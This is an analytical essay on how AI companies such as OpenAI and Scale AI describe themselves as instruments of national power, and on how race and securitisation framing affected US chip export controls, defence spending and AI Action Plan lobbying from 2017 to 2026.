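# How AI Developers Describe Themselves as Instruments of National Power, and the Effects on Policy and Safety

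## Background: security language and the idea of an AI race

Companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the Chinese firm DeepSeek, often describe their technology as a source of national power. In essays, testimony and lobbying papers, their leaders argue that AI will decide which countries lead economically and militarily. They present their work as part of a contest between states, above all the United States and China. Writers on AI policy call these companies developers or labs. A developer's self-description is its public account of what it is, whom it serves and why its technology matters.

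Officials hear these self-descriptions while they decide on chip exports, military contracts and safety rules, and many researchers worry that talk of a race makes AI development more dangerous. Judging the effects on policy and safety requires some theory of how an issue comes to be treated as a security issue. It also requires care with the word "race", which people use in at least three senses.

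### How an issue becomes a security issue

In 1998 Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde published *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, the standard statement of what scholars of international relations call securitisation. Some academics then wanted "security" to cover poverty, human rights and the environment as well as armies and borders. Buzan and Wæver, the leading members of the "Copenhagen School", distrusted this. According to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), a short guide to the theory, the school feared that calling these problems security issues would put the state at the centre of each one and invite responses beyond the control of law. So its members shifted from asking what security is to studying how people turn an issue into a security issue.

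In their account, someone with standing (a minister, say, or a member of the military or economic elite) first declares that something valuable faces a threat to its survival. The theory calls the speaker the securitising actor and the valuable thing the referent object. The referent object is often the state, but it can be an industry, a national identity or an ecosystem. An audience, which may be the public or a handful of officials, then accepts or rejects the claim. If the audience accepts it, the issue moves "beyond the established rules of the game", in the book's phrase, and measures that would normally be unacceptable become legitimate, such as special powers, suspended rights or the use of force.

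Until the audience accepts the claim, the theorists call it only a securitising move. They borrowed from the philosopher J. L. Austin the idea that people can do things by speaking. A person who says "I do" at a wedding is getting married, not reporting on a marriage. Léonard and Kaunert, who have written on the audience's role in the theory, also distinguish between using language to report and using it to act.

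Securitisation theory concerns whether people are persuaded that something is a threat, and leaves open whether the threat is real. Critical Legal Thinking gives the example of road accidents, which kill far more people than terrorism in a typical year, though only terrorism has been used to justify mass surveillance and war. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) makes the same point about AI, arguing that a successful securitisation shows only that the portrayal of a threat persuaded people. A developer's use of security language therefore does not show that the developer is wrong or insincere. Some critics of the Copenhagen School think climate change is so serious that somebody ought to securitise it, and a person could hold the same view about advanced AI in the hands of a hostile state.

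The theory fits AI companies a little awkwardly. A minister who declares an emergency can often act on it, whereas a company can only ask the government to act. It is also hard to say which measures count as exceptional. Faster permits for data centres and larger defence budgets are ordinary politics, even when a speaker presents them as necessary for survival. Stritzel (2007) complained that the Copenhagen School's attempt at a full theory was often too vague, and the AI cases support this criticism.

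Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded twenty-five American texts on AI and found two kinds of security language, one of threat and one of risk. The language of threat names an adversary, stresses urgency and justifies exceptional steps. The language of risk describes diffuse future harms with no particular enemy, and leads to precaution and regulation. Passages coded for regulation overlapped with passages coded for "risk" 66 times and with those coded for "adversary" once. Passages on militarisation overlapped with "adversary" 18 times. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mostly used the language of risk.

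They also separate claims that AI endangers a nation from claims that it endangers humanity. Scholars call the second kind macrosecuritisation. The two can coexist, but claims about national danger tend to undercut the international coordination needed to address a danger to humanity. Their corpus is small and draws on government bodies, technical and scientific organisations, and the press. AI companies are not one of these groups, so the corpus cannot show how developers talk.

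### Four self-descriptions

Developers describe themselves in roughly four ways, which differ mainly in whom the company claims to serve and therefore in what it can plausibly ask for.

A company that presents itself as a builder for all humanity claims to work for people in every country. OpenAI's stated mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, is the familiar example. AGI means an AI system able to do most intellectual work at human level or above. The dangers such a company names usually come from the technology itself or from its misuse by anyone, and it fits this self-description to ask for public trust and common rules.

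A developer that presents itself as an instrument of the democracies claims to serve a group of allied countries, and the threat it describes is that an authoritarian state will get powerful AI first. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history of how the American technology industry has talked about an AI race, gives the example of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In a 2024 essay he described an "entente strategy", in which allied countries would scale up AI quickly while restricting their rivals' access to chips. A company that talks this way has reason to ask for export controls, which are government limits on selling chips, chipmaking equipment or models abroad.

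Companies that supply the state make a narrower claim, that the armed forces need what they sell. Palantir, which sells data and AI software to militaries, and Scale AI, which prepares data for AI developers, both cited China when pressing for a larger Pentagon AI budget. Chatham House (2026), the London foreign-policy institute, uses the term "patriotic tech" for the growing role of commercial AI firms in defence. It sees gains in strategic capacity from this trend, but also the risk of a powerful tech-military complex.

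A national champion goes further and treats its own success as the country's. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the US Senate in 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". The "we" covers both the company and the country. A national champion typically asks the government to leave it alone or give it help that foreign firms do not get.

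One company can use all four self-descriptions, sometimes in a single document. A company can also sell to an army without claiming to be more than a vendor. Changes in the mix over time deserve attention, as do mismatches between how a company describes itself and what it requests, such as when a company that claims to speak for humanity asks for an advantage over a large part of it.

### Three races

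Race framing describes AI development as a contest that one country will win and others will lose. It is often also zero-sum, meaning one country's gain is another's loss. But the word "race" hides large differences.

An arms race is a competition in weapons. Militaries do compete over AI for targeting, drones and cyber operations, but *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 scholarly works, found that scholars tend not to call AI competition as a whole an arms race. Many prefer "technology race" because AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to a missile. *The Algorithms of August* (2018), published by the Washington defence think tank CNAS, also treated AI as a general-purpose technology, but predicted many AI arms races rather than a single face-off between the United States and China, since many countries and some armed groups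 would develop their own algorithms.

A commercial race is a competition between firms for customers, capital and researchers. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) discusses the military and corporate races separately but finds that in both, taking part serves each competitor's short-term interest and leaves everyone worse off. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) also distinguishes two races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers, and judges that no meaningful regulation restrains either.

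A race to AGI differs from commercial races and arms races because it has a finishing line. The idea is persuasive because of a further assumption, that the first to arrive gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could dominate all rivals lastingly. Commercial races can have several winners, and arms races can settle into a balance. The AGI race is fully zero-sum only if winning it confers lasting dominance, so the claim that a country must win at any cost depends mostly on this assumption.

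*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the argument that states should race to build AGI because they face a prisoner's dilemma. In that argument, each of two states can hold back or race, which means accepting some loss of safety for a competitive edge. Holding back means losing if the rival races, and racing means winning if the rival holds back, so each state does better by racing whatever the other does. Both end up in a dangerous contest that neither would have chosen over mutual restraint. The paper argues that these payoffs are wrong because racing makes the rival more likely to race, the prize may be smaller than it looks, and the winner also bears the added risk of catastrophe. If that is right, racing is not in a state's own interest, even leaving aside the effects on the rest of the world.

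*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) includes a debate over whether the greatest risks come from the ambiguous period before AGI or from the race itself. Whether China is racing to AGI at all is also disputed. In practice, speakers conflate the three races. Evidence that Chinese firms sell good, cheap models is relevant to a commercial race, but it is weak evidence that the Chinese government is racing to build AGI.

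### Risks of the rhetoric and risks of the race

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, the Cambridge researchers Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the potential risks of a race narrative from those of an actual competitive race. This is the most important distinction for understanding the effects of developers' language. The risks they named included an incentive to cut corners on safety and governance, and a greater chance of conflict. They wrote that the rhetoric also reflected real shifts in strategy, as industry groups competed for a limited pool of researchers and states such as China announced ambitious goals. They also looked for other ways to frame the rush to powerful AI that would encourage collaboration.

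Talk of an AI race can create risks even when nobody is racing, because governments act on what they believe. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned that the mere perception of an arms race could lead great powers to neglect safety and security, and that race dynamics could hinder cooperation and make miscalculation more likely. Chatham House (2023) argued that a state acting as if it were in a race might skip ethical principles it would otherwise keep, or come to value them only as a means of getting ahead. A set of Cambridge essays, reported in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, argues that the framing can be self-fulfilling even if it was inaccurate at first. If one government speeds up because it hears that a rival is racing, the rival then has evidence of a race.

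An actual race does harm through the incentives it creates, even if every company and minister speaks only of cooperation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) starts from the claim that building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely. Competitors who care enormously about being first will therefore spend less time and money on safety research. They will also find it harder to share the safety research they do, and they will keep more secrets, leaving less information for public debate. Even responsible actors could cut corners if they fear that a rival might turn a lead into a decisive advantage.

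More careful language would help if belief drives the harm, but it would change little if incentives do, and the parties would then need rules or agreements they can check. Both probably contribute to the harm and reinforce each other, so it is hard to tell how much the language does on its own. The works above mostly describe plausible mechanisms without measuring them. Formal models and experiments go somewhat further.

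### From China's AI plan to the chip controls

Transformer dates American fear of losing an AI race to 2017, when China's State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. That year, Vladimir Putin also said that whoever led in AI would rule the world. American defence circles quickly took notice, and the consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS sponsored an article in *The Atlantic* that compared the moment to the space race.

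Race language is older than the Chinese plan. CSET searched more than 4,000 English-language articles from Reuters, Defense One and *Foreign Affairs*, published between 2012 and 2019, for descriptions of AI as a competition. The number of such articles grew over the period, but their share of all AI coverage peaked in 2015, two years before the plan. The count includes rivalries between companies, so it does not refute Transformer's date for the fear of China in particular. It does suggest that people were already describing AI as a competition, and that the plan gave them a specific opponent. Most of the articles used the frame only to explain events. Among Americans who used it to argue for change, the largest groups came from the technology sector, the Senate and the Department of Defense.

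By 2019 the White House had an American AI Initiative, the Pentagon had an AI strategy, and Defense Secretary Mark Esper was urging technology companies to work with the military. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) argued that the "arms race" story was based on a mistaken view of the risks and created new ones.

Congress created the National Security Commission on AI, which was chaired by Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive. In its 2021 report, the commission warned that the United States was not prepared and that China's progress "should concern all Americans". It asked for more federal research money, a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial AI providers, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. Many of the commissioners were industry insiders, so the technology sector was helping to write official advice about how much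 the state should buy from it. This was a conflict of interest, though one to be expected in any commission that needed people who understood the technology.

In October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Biden administration sharply restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment to make them. It aimed to limit China's compute, the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI models. Transformer says the wider strategy of containment arose "partly" from the belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. Citing a report in *WIRED*, it says a few people who had worked at CSET and the White House science office laid the groundwork for the controls. One of them, Jason Matheny, had also worked at the Schmidt commission.

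This is close to the full securitisation sequence: speakers with authority, a nation presented as under threat, an official audience that accepted the claim, and a severe measure. Even so, the administration acted through existing export law, and the account does not trace the controls to lobbying by OpenAI or Anthropic. Transformer is also not a neutral source, because its article draws on a paper that its author co-wrote against the race narrative, and its main funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), also paid for work at CSET.

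### Five questions for every case

A developer's words and a government's decision can coincide without one having caused the other. Five questions help to distinguish them, and Transformer's account of Scale AI's campaign for military AI spending shows how to apply these questions.

1. What did the company say? Its then chief executive, Alexandr Wang, said that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI, and that the country quickest to bring new technology into warfare wins.
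2. To whom? A subcommittee of the House Armed Services Committee, whose members help to set defence policy.
3. What did it ask for? A bigger Pentagon budget for AI, from which Scale AI stood to gain.
4. What followed? Nothing that clearly came from the testimony. Wang spoke in July 2023, when the rise in the Pentagon's AI budget request, from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, was already under way. Scale AI's $249 million defence contract dates from 2022, before he spoke.
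5. What else could explain it? For the larger budget, quite a lot. The Schmidt commission had recommended a much larger increase in 2021, Esper had wanted closer work with technology firms since 2019, and the arrival of ChatGPT would have raised any defence ministry's interest in AI, whatever Wang told the subcommittee.

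## OpenAI: from serving humanity to "democratic AI"

Scale AI was seeking Pentagon business, so its chief executive's talk of war was unsurprising. OpenAI's position is harder to explain because the company began by claiming to work for everyone. Six years after it put that claim in a charter, its chief executive, Sam Altman, was asking Washington to help one group of countries beat another.

### The Charter and the private pitch

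OpenAI published its Charter in 2018, when it was still a non-profit laboratory. It defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and declared that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary, such as a trustee, manages another's affairs and must put that person's interests first. Humanity cannot sue to enforce such a duty, so OpenAI's declaration was closer to a promise.

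The most unusual commitment was that OpenAI would stop competing with and start assisting any other "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. It would work out the details case by case, but said a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

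Unlike the two sides in a prisoner's dilemma, neither of which holds back, OpenAI announced in advance that it would hold back if another project shared its values, took safety seriously and was close to success. OpenAI would presumably judge whether a project met these conditions, which gave it wide discretion. But nationality was not a condition, and the Charter mentions no country, so a Chinese lab could in principle have qualified.

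Transformer, relaying an investigation in *The New Yorker*, reports that as early as 2017 Altman privately warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of public money to keep up. When officials pressed him for a source, he replied, "I've heard things," according to Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction*. *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026) adds that intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a programme. One official who looked into it concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

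All three retellings depend on the same magazine report, which appeared about nine years after the conversations, and none of them names the official. The official was also guessing at Altman's motive. Altman may have believed a rumour, and a rumour of a secret state project was not absurd in the year Beijing published its national AI plan. If the account is accurate, Altman was already using the language of national rivalry with people who might influence budgets before OpenAI published its Charter about benefiting humanity.

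### The 2024 op-ed

The public change came on 25 July 2024, when *The Washington Post* published Altman's op-ed "Who will control the future of AI?" In the op-ed, quoted in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure 'democratic AI'* (Ma, 2024), Altman described two possible futures and wrote that "there is no third option." Either the United States and its allies develop AI that spreads the technology's benefits and opens access to it, or governments or movements that "don't share our values" use AI to cement and expand their power.

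He argued that America led in AI but that authoritarian governments would spend enormous sums to overtake it. As evidence of their ambition, he cited Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever led in AI would rule the world and China's goal of leading the field by 2030, both of which dated from seven years earlier. He warned that if such governments took the lead, they would keep the technology's benefits to themselves, force companies everywhere to hand over user data, and build new cyberweapons. He concluded that democracies needed a coalition led by America.

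Altman's 2024 argument is weak where it claims that only two futures are possible. It is also possible that no country will gain a lasting lead, that a democratic government or a company will abuse the technology, or that the systems will escape their developers' control. OpenAI's 2018 Charter presented the race itself as the danger because it could move too fast for safety, which could happen whichever side won. By 2024, Altman was warning instead about losing the race.

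Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024) sets out his four requests:

- **Security.** Government and industry should jointly develop defences against the theft of model weights (the trained parameters of a model) and training data.
- **Infrastructure.** Policymakers should work with companies to build far more data centres and power plants. Altman's precedent was the early laying of fibre-optic and coaxial cable, which he credited with keeping America at the centre of the digital revolution for decades.
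- **Commercial diplomacy.** Washington should clarify its export controls and foreign investment rules, including which chips, training data and code other countries' data centres may house.
- **Global governance.** The world needs new institutions for AI. Altman suggested two models, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and ICANN, the body that coordinates internet domain names.

The last request is vague, since the IAEA sends inspectors into nuclear plants while ICANN mostly keeps web addresses consistent. A developer would find an AI version of ICANN much easier to accept. The Center for AI Policy, a group that lobbied Congress to require safe AI, replied to the op-ed the same day. In *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed* (2024), its director agreed about cybersecurity and clear export controls but thought the op-ed didn't address the full problem. GZERO Media's *What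 Sam Altman wants from Washington* described a "general undertone" that Washington should trust the industry to regulate itself.

Altman was speaking to officials of both parties three months before a presidential election. He told Axios that he did not see "the level of seriousness that this warrants" in Washington, and that OpenAI would "proudly work with" whoever won.

### OpenAI for Countries and OpenAI for Government

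In January 2025 Altman stood beside President Trump to announce Stargate, a $500 billion plan to build data centres in the United States with the software company Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank. In March, OpenAI sent the White House a long list of policy requests centred on competition with China. In May, the company launched a product based on the op-ed's idea.

Under OpenAI for Countries, launched on 7 May 2025, OpenAI offered to help governments build data centres in their own countries, to supply their citizens with a version of ChatGPT adapted to local language and culture, and to set up national start-up funds using both local money and its own. In return, partner countries would invest in expanding Stargate. OpenAI wanted ten such projects in the first phase (OpenAI, 2025).

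The launch text also defines democratic AI as AI that "protects and incorporates long-standing democratic principles". Its examples are the freedom to choose how to use and direct AI, limits on governments using AI to amass control, and a free market. The list does not include elections, and OpenAI did not require partners to be democracies. The first partner was the United Arab Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes the deal with the Emirati firm G42 and several American companies as coordinated with the US government and "rooted in democratic values".

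One reasonable defence of this is that a Gulf monarchy will buy AI from somebody, and a Washington-approved contract may impose better terms than a Chinese supplier would. But then "democratic" describes where the technology comes from more than how the customer is governed. OpenAI came close to saying so in a paper on the programme's security, where one of its three guiding principles was to build a coalition to promote "U.S.-built democratic AI". Another was to "extend and maintain our technology leadership", though OpenAI did not specify whether "our" meant the company's or the country's.

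In a June 2025 paper on energy and infrastructure, OpenAI (2025) described Stargate as a "strategic capability" that would protect American and allied national security. The company contrasted American efforts with those of a China "advancing its autocratic version of AI", and noted that Beijing had approved ten new nuclear reactors the year before. The same month, it launched OpenAI for Government, which brought its existing work for American public agencies under one name. Its first contract was a Pentagon pilot worth up to $200 million, for uses ranging from administration to cyber defence.

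OpenAI was now also a supplier to the state, and a classified military contract followed. Altman later defended this role on democratic grounds too. In remarks quoted in Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says ‘Government Should Be More Powerful Than Corporations.’ Which Government?*, he argued that governments are "supposed to be more powerful than private companies" and that it would be bad for society if firms refused to work for a government because they disliked whoever was in charge.

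### How exporting AI can be a security policy

In the op-ed, "commercial diplomacy" meant a set of rules for selling AI abroad. OpenAI for Countries shows how the rules could work as a security measure. The US government decides which countries may receive advanced chips and on what terms. A country that accepts the terms builds its data centres with American equipment, trains its officials on American models and has less reason to buy Chinese ones. If the country breaks the rules, the US government can threaten to withhold later chip shipments. The country's investment in Stargate also pays for more computing power in the United States.

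Each of these steps also earns OpenAI money or lowers its costs. The company gains users, access to data centres that others help finance, and foreign capital for its own building programme. The Next Web's *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch* says that exporting American AI to friendly states is "also a fair description of OpenAI's addressable market".

Altman called these sales a security measure because he thought they would spread values along with technology. The AI contest, he wrote in a line quoted by The Christian Science Monitor, is "about exporting the values that the technology upholds". The argument has some merit, because whoever trains a model influences how it responds to political questions and which requests it refuses, and whoever hosts it may be able to read what people type. A country that imports the system therefore accepts some of those decisions. Altman used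 the same reasoning when he warned that authoritarian governments, if they led in AI, would demand other countries' user data.

But OpenAI for Countries makes the claim less certain. The company promised partners sovereignty over their data and a product adapted to their culture, and the more control a partner gets, the fewer of OpenAI's values it needs to accept. If OpenAI keeps control, the partner depends on an American company, and The Christian Science Monitor reports worries about infrastructure under American interests. OpenAI leaned towards keeping control in its security paper, which said that no person or organisation would gain access to its models or systems without its direct approval. It would also assess the risks of each new deployment, because some models might be too dangerous for some locations. These safeguards cover only OpenAI's models, so a partner could still use other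 software in the same data centre to watch dissidents.

Open-weight models complicate the argument further. In August 2025 OpenAI released two, called gpt-oss, its first in years. The Next Web counts this in favour of Altman's case, since open weights are the version of the technology "that actually travels" to allied developers. But unfriendly developers can get them just as easily and retrain them to drop whatever values OpenAI put in.

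### The charge of self-interest

Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, made the fullest case against the op-ed a month after it appeared. She read it as securitisation that presented a China with advanced AI as the threat to the nation's survival. In her view, competition with China was almost the only argument that could still win both parties' support for large public spending. Altman was asking for public-private partnerships to build the infrastructure his own company needed.

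Werner also objected to Altman's use of "we" for both himself and the United States. An American "we" need not include any particular AI company. She points out that during the Manhattan Project and the Cold War, the government took charge of physics and told many physicists to cooperate or step aside. It could do the same with AI. Altman offered only two answers to the question of who will control AI, leaving out the possibility that the American government would control it without him.

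The programme for other countries drew similar criticism. Fortune's *OpenAI’s Stargate plans to sell ‘democratic AI’ to the world* said it offered few details and a lot of rhetoric that cast both OpenAI and the United States as benevolent. Stargate had not yet finished its first planned data centre, in Abilene, Texas.

A conclusion can be true even if a company benefits from it. Werner herself thinks AI is too powerful to let rivals have the advantage, and she finds in Altman's early writings a deep conviction that the contest is winner-take-all. Her better argument is about the consequences of such claims, and it holds even if Altman was sincere. Chinese leaders also read American newspapers, and if they believe that whoever falls behind in AI will be permanently subject to the leader, they have reason to speed up or to disrupt the supply of chips.

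### The danger changes in 2026

By the spring of 2026, OpenAI was describing different dangers in its main public texts. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) again offered two futures, but the bad one was now a "small handful of companies" controlling superintelligence, and the good one was power spread among people. He mentioned neither China nor authoritarian governments. In its June policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) called the safety of the most advanced models "a national security and public safety issue", and again named no foreign adversary. It listed the dangers as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and asked Congress to require federal evaluations of the most capable models. In the terms of Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, this is the language of risk, whereas the 2024 op-ed used the language of threat.

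Altman still wanted America to lead. On 1 July 2026 he proposed in the *Financial Times* a US-led international forum that would set standards, assess risks and make AI available to countries and companies that follow the rules. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports that he wanted it to guard against "commercial pressures that can lead to unsafe racing", and that he thought no single country should dominate AI. The forum looks like commercial diplomacy opened to more countries. They would still get American AI in return for accepting rules made under American leadership, but access would now depend on following those rules, which in principle an autocracy could do. SiliconANGLE points out that enforcement would be difficult because outsiders can see little of what happens inside a data centre.

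Later that July Altman applied the word "authoritarian" to a new target, telling a podcast that one of his greatest fears was "AI authoritarianism", by which he meant a group of people or a company believing it could control the world. *OpenAI CEO'su Altman, dünyada "yapay zeka otoriterliği" oluşmasından korktuğunu söyledi* (Demir, 2026) reports that he called some other companies' visions very frightening. By September, after OpenAI had paused some of its own training, he was calling the company "unapologetically on Team Humanity" in a post that also said "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", as quoted in The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*.

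This version also suits OpenAI's business. The Decoder noted that Altman's principles leave out a market with many competing providers. If decentralisation means that everybody can use a powerful model, one company can supply everybody and still call the result decentralised.

### Did the language follow the money?

If customers and investors drove OpenAI's language, the language should have changed after they did. The record is more awkward than that.

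OpenAI needed capital from the start. The alleged 2017 pitch was a request for billions in government funding, and in the Charter OpenAI expected "to marshal substantial resources". The government billions did not follow, but OpenAI raised private money, including $13 billion from Microsoft. Through the early part of this growth, OpenAI still spoke publicly of benefiting all of humanity. In the essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*, it still cited its promise to assist a rival and its cap on shareholders' returns as protection against reckless incentives.

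The op-ed therefore came after OpenAI had become a large commercial company, but about six months before Stargate and almost a year before OpenAI for Countries and OpenAI for Government. Altman was describing a partnership with the state before most of it existed. One sign of it had come weeks earlier when, as Ma notes, OpenAI put Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, on its board's new safety and security committee.

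This order of events is consistent with a company preparing a market, but also with a chief executive who believed his own argument and then built a business on it. The op-ed explains little of the government's interest, because the Biden administration had restricted chip sales to China in 2022 and officials in Washington were already receptive to this kind of argument.

The 2026 texts count against the simplest version of the critics' theory, that a need for money reliably produces talk of China. OpenAI still needed a lot of capital, and Altman admitted that the company was "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small", yet China was not prominent in his principles. Perhaps OpenAI needed the argument less once it had the government's attention, or perhaps its leaders had become more worried about the technology itself. The public texts are not enough to tell which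 explanation is right.

The removal of the word "safely" from OpenAI's mission statement coincides more closely with the change in the company's structure. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, connects the removal with OpenAI's restructuring into a for-profit business. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, compared the successive versions and found that the 2024 one cut several sentences to a single line, which keeps the aim of ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity" but doesn't mention safety.

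### What remains of the Charter

OpenAI still states its mission in almost the same words as in 2018. Its promise to avoid concentrating power has become more prominent, as the first of Altman's five principles. OpenAI has kept its commitment to stay at the cutting edge. The principles omit the "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity without renouncing it. The proposed forum keeps the Charter's plan to build a "global community" to address AGI's challenges, but would put the United States in charge.

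Euronews (2026) compared the principles with the Charter in April and reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safety-conscious rival. Yet the Charter was still on the company's website in late June, including its promise to stop competing with such a rival and assist it. The closest the principles come to that promise is an expectation that OpenAI will at times have to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further.

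That is broader than the old promise in one respect, because it could apply even when OpenAI is ahead. But it includes no condition that would trigger it and no commitment to stop competing, so an outsider could rarely show that OpenAI had broken it. Altman also promised to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change". He did not mention the Charter or say whether the new principles replace it.

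## The AI Action Plan and the argument that regulation helps China

OpenAI's requests to the White House in March 2025 were mostly about American law. They relied on an argument technology companies had used for years, that rules help China because they slow American developers and don't bind Chinese ones. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, traces this argument to the mid-2010s. It found the argument in campaigns against a federal data protection law, a package of antitrust bills in 2022 and a proposed AI accountability bill.

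### What senators heard in 2023 and 2024

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines how industry's view of AI reached legislators. It covers six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and about 15 hours of testimony. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interest they represented, then grouped passages of one to six lines into themes, looking for beliefs that industry witnesses voiced and senators adopted.

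Witnesses and senators repeatedly said that AI would bring enormous benefits, that nobody could stop it, and that American companies were doing necessary work that promoted the country's values and interests. Leach calls the last belief AI nationalism. The chief executive of DeepMedia, which detects deepfakes, cautioned senators against "the Chinese model approach" and contrasted it with a market-driven American one. Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the values of the Communist Party, and asked how to promote AI that strengthens open markets and democracy. Leach concludes that such talk shuts out criticism, because limits on the companies start to look anti-American.

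The study shows that senators and executives used similar language, but not that the senators learned it from the executives. Coons could have formed his view of Beijing from other sources. Leach picked representative passages and gives no count of how often each theme appeared, and the number of witnesses is 21 in the method but 16 in the findings. The category of AI nationalism is also very broad. It includes Altman's wish that new laws not stop small companies and open-source researchers from innovating, even though that remark mentions no other country.

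The industry did not simply oppose rules at that point. At the first of these hearings, in May 2023, Altman asked Congress for an agency to license the most capable models. Two years later, at a Senate hearing on AI competitiveness, he wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow us down" (quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri, 2025).

### SB 1047 and the "AI War" advertisement

When California legislators debated SB 1047 in 2024, opponents made early use of the argument that regulation helps China. The bill would have required developers to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. According to Transformer, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, where Californians were urged to contact their assembly members and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

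The legislature passed the bill anyway, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He said it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of whether anyone used them in risky settings. He may have had other reasons, since many AI companies are based in California and several lobbied against the bill. But his explanation gives little support to the idea that he vetoed the bill out of fear of China.

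The language grew harsher in January 2025. The day after attending President Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI ran a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* that read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War." A QR code linked to a letter about China's growing capabilities and a five-point plan for winning. Wang had told Congress in 2023 that AI would decide wars, but he was now calling the whole competition a war, including the commercial competition to sell software.

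Wang's letter was a nearly pure securitising move, addressed to the one person who could act on it unilaterally. It is unclear whether it changed anything. The day before the advertisement appeared, Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI, and DeepSeek had released R1, a reasoning model that soon gave American companies a much better example of Chinese competition than anything in the letter.

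### What four developers asked for

On 23 January Trump signed an executive order that made "America's global AI dominance" official policy and called for an AI Action Plan. His science office asked the public for ideas on 6 February. By the March deadline it had received 8,755 comments, according to the law firm Mintz (2025).

OpenAI (2025) relied on arguments about China the most. Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of the country and found that OpenAI used it to justify every policy proposal. OpenAI listed four strategic advantages for China. Two are China's power to marshal money, energy and talent, and its Belt and Road programme of foreign infrastructure, which OpenAI expected China to use to push its AI on countries that need funds. The other two come from laws in democracies that OpenAI wanted changed. OpenAI argued that US state AI laws help China because they are easier to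 enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones, and that copyright helps China because Chinese developers will probably train on the same material without respecting anyone's rights.

To deal with the state laws, OpenAI proposed a "purely voluntary" partnership between AI companies and the federal government. Companies that joined would share information about risks and capabilities in return for classified intelligence about threats, an easier path to government contracts, and protection from state rules on the security of frontier models. OpenAI counted 781 proposed AI bills in the states that year. The only state bill it named was SB 1047, which had failed six months earlier.

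OpenAI used its strongest language on copyright. It said that if Chinese developers could train on everything while American companies lost the protection of fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without permission, "the race for AI is effectively over." For data centres, it wanted tax credits, government purchase guarantees, lighter environmental review and emergency powers to prioritise turbines and transformers. It also asked federal agencies to approve AI tools faster. One criterion it suggested, which it would easily have met, was that the supplier have a model in the top 20 of a recognised ranking.

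On exports, OpenAI wanted to keep the Biden administration's "diffusion rule", which sorted countries into three tiers for access to American chips, but it wanted more countries in the top tier and no national caps. Under its proposal, data centres in friendly countries could be required to exclude Huawei chips and Chinese models that threatened privacy or intellectual property. Fortune (2025) reported that many readers took this as a criticism of DeepSeek.

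Google made many of the same requests but said less about China. Maginative's *Google Pushes for Pro-Innovation AI Policy* contrasts Google's emphasis on economic growth with OpenAI's emphasis on geopolitical conflict. Still, Abiri quotes passages in which Google says policy decisions will determine the outcome of a "global AI competition" and also asks for federal law to override state laws on frontier models. In its summary, Google put investment first, especially in energy. It also asked for continued fair use exceptions, as MLex's *Google seeks AI investment, adoption from US government* (2025) notes, and argued that developers should not be responsible when customers misuse their models.

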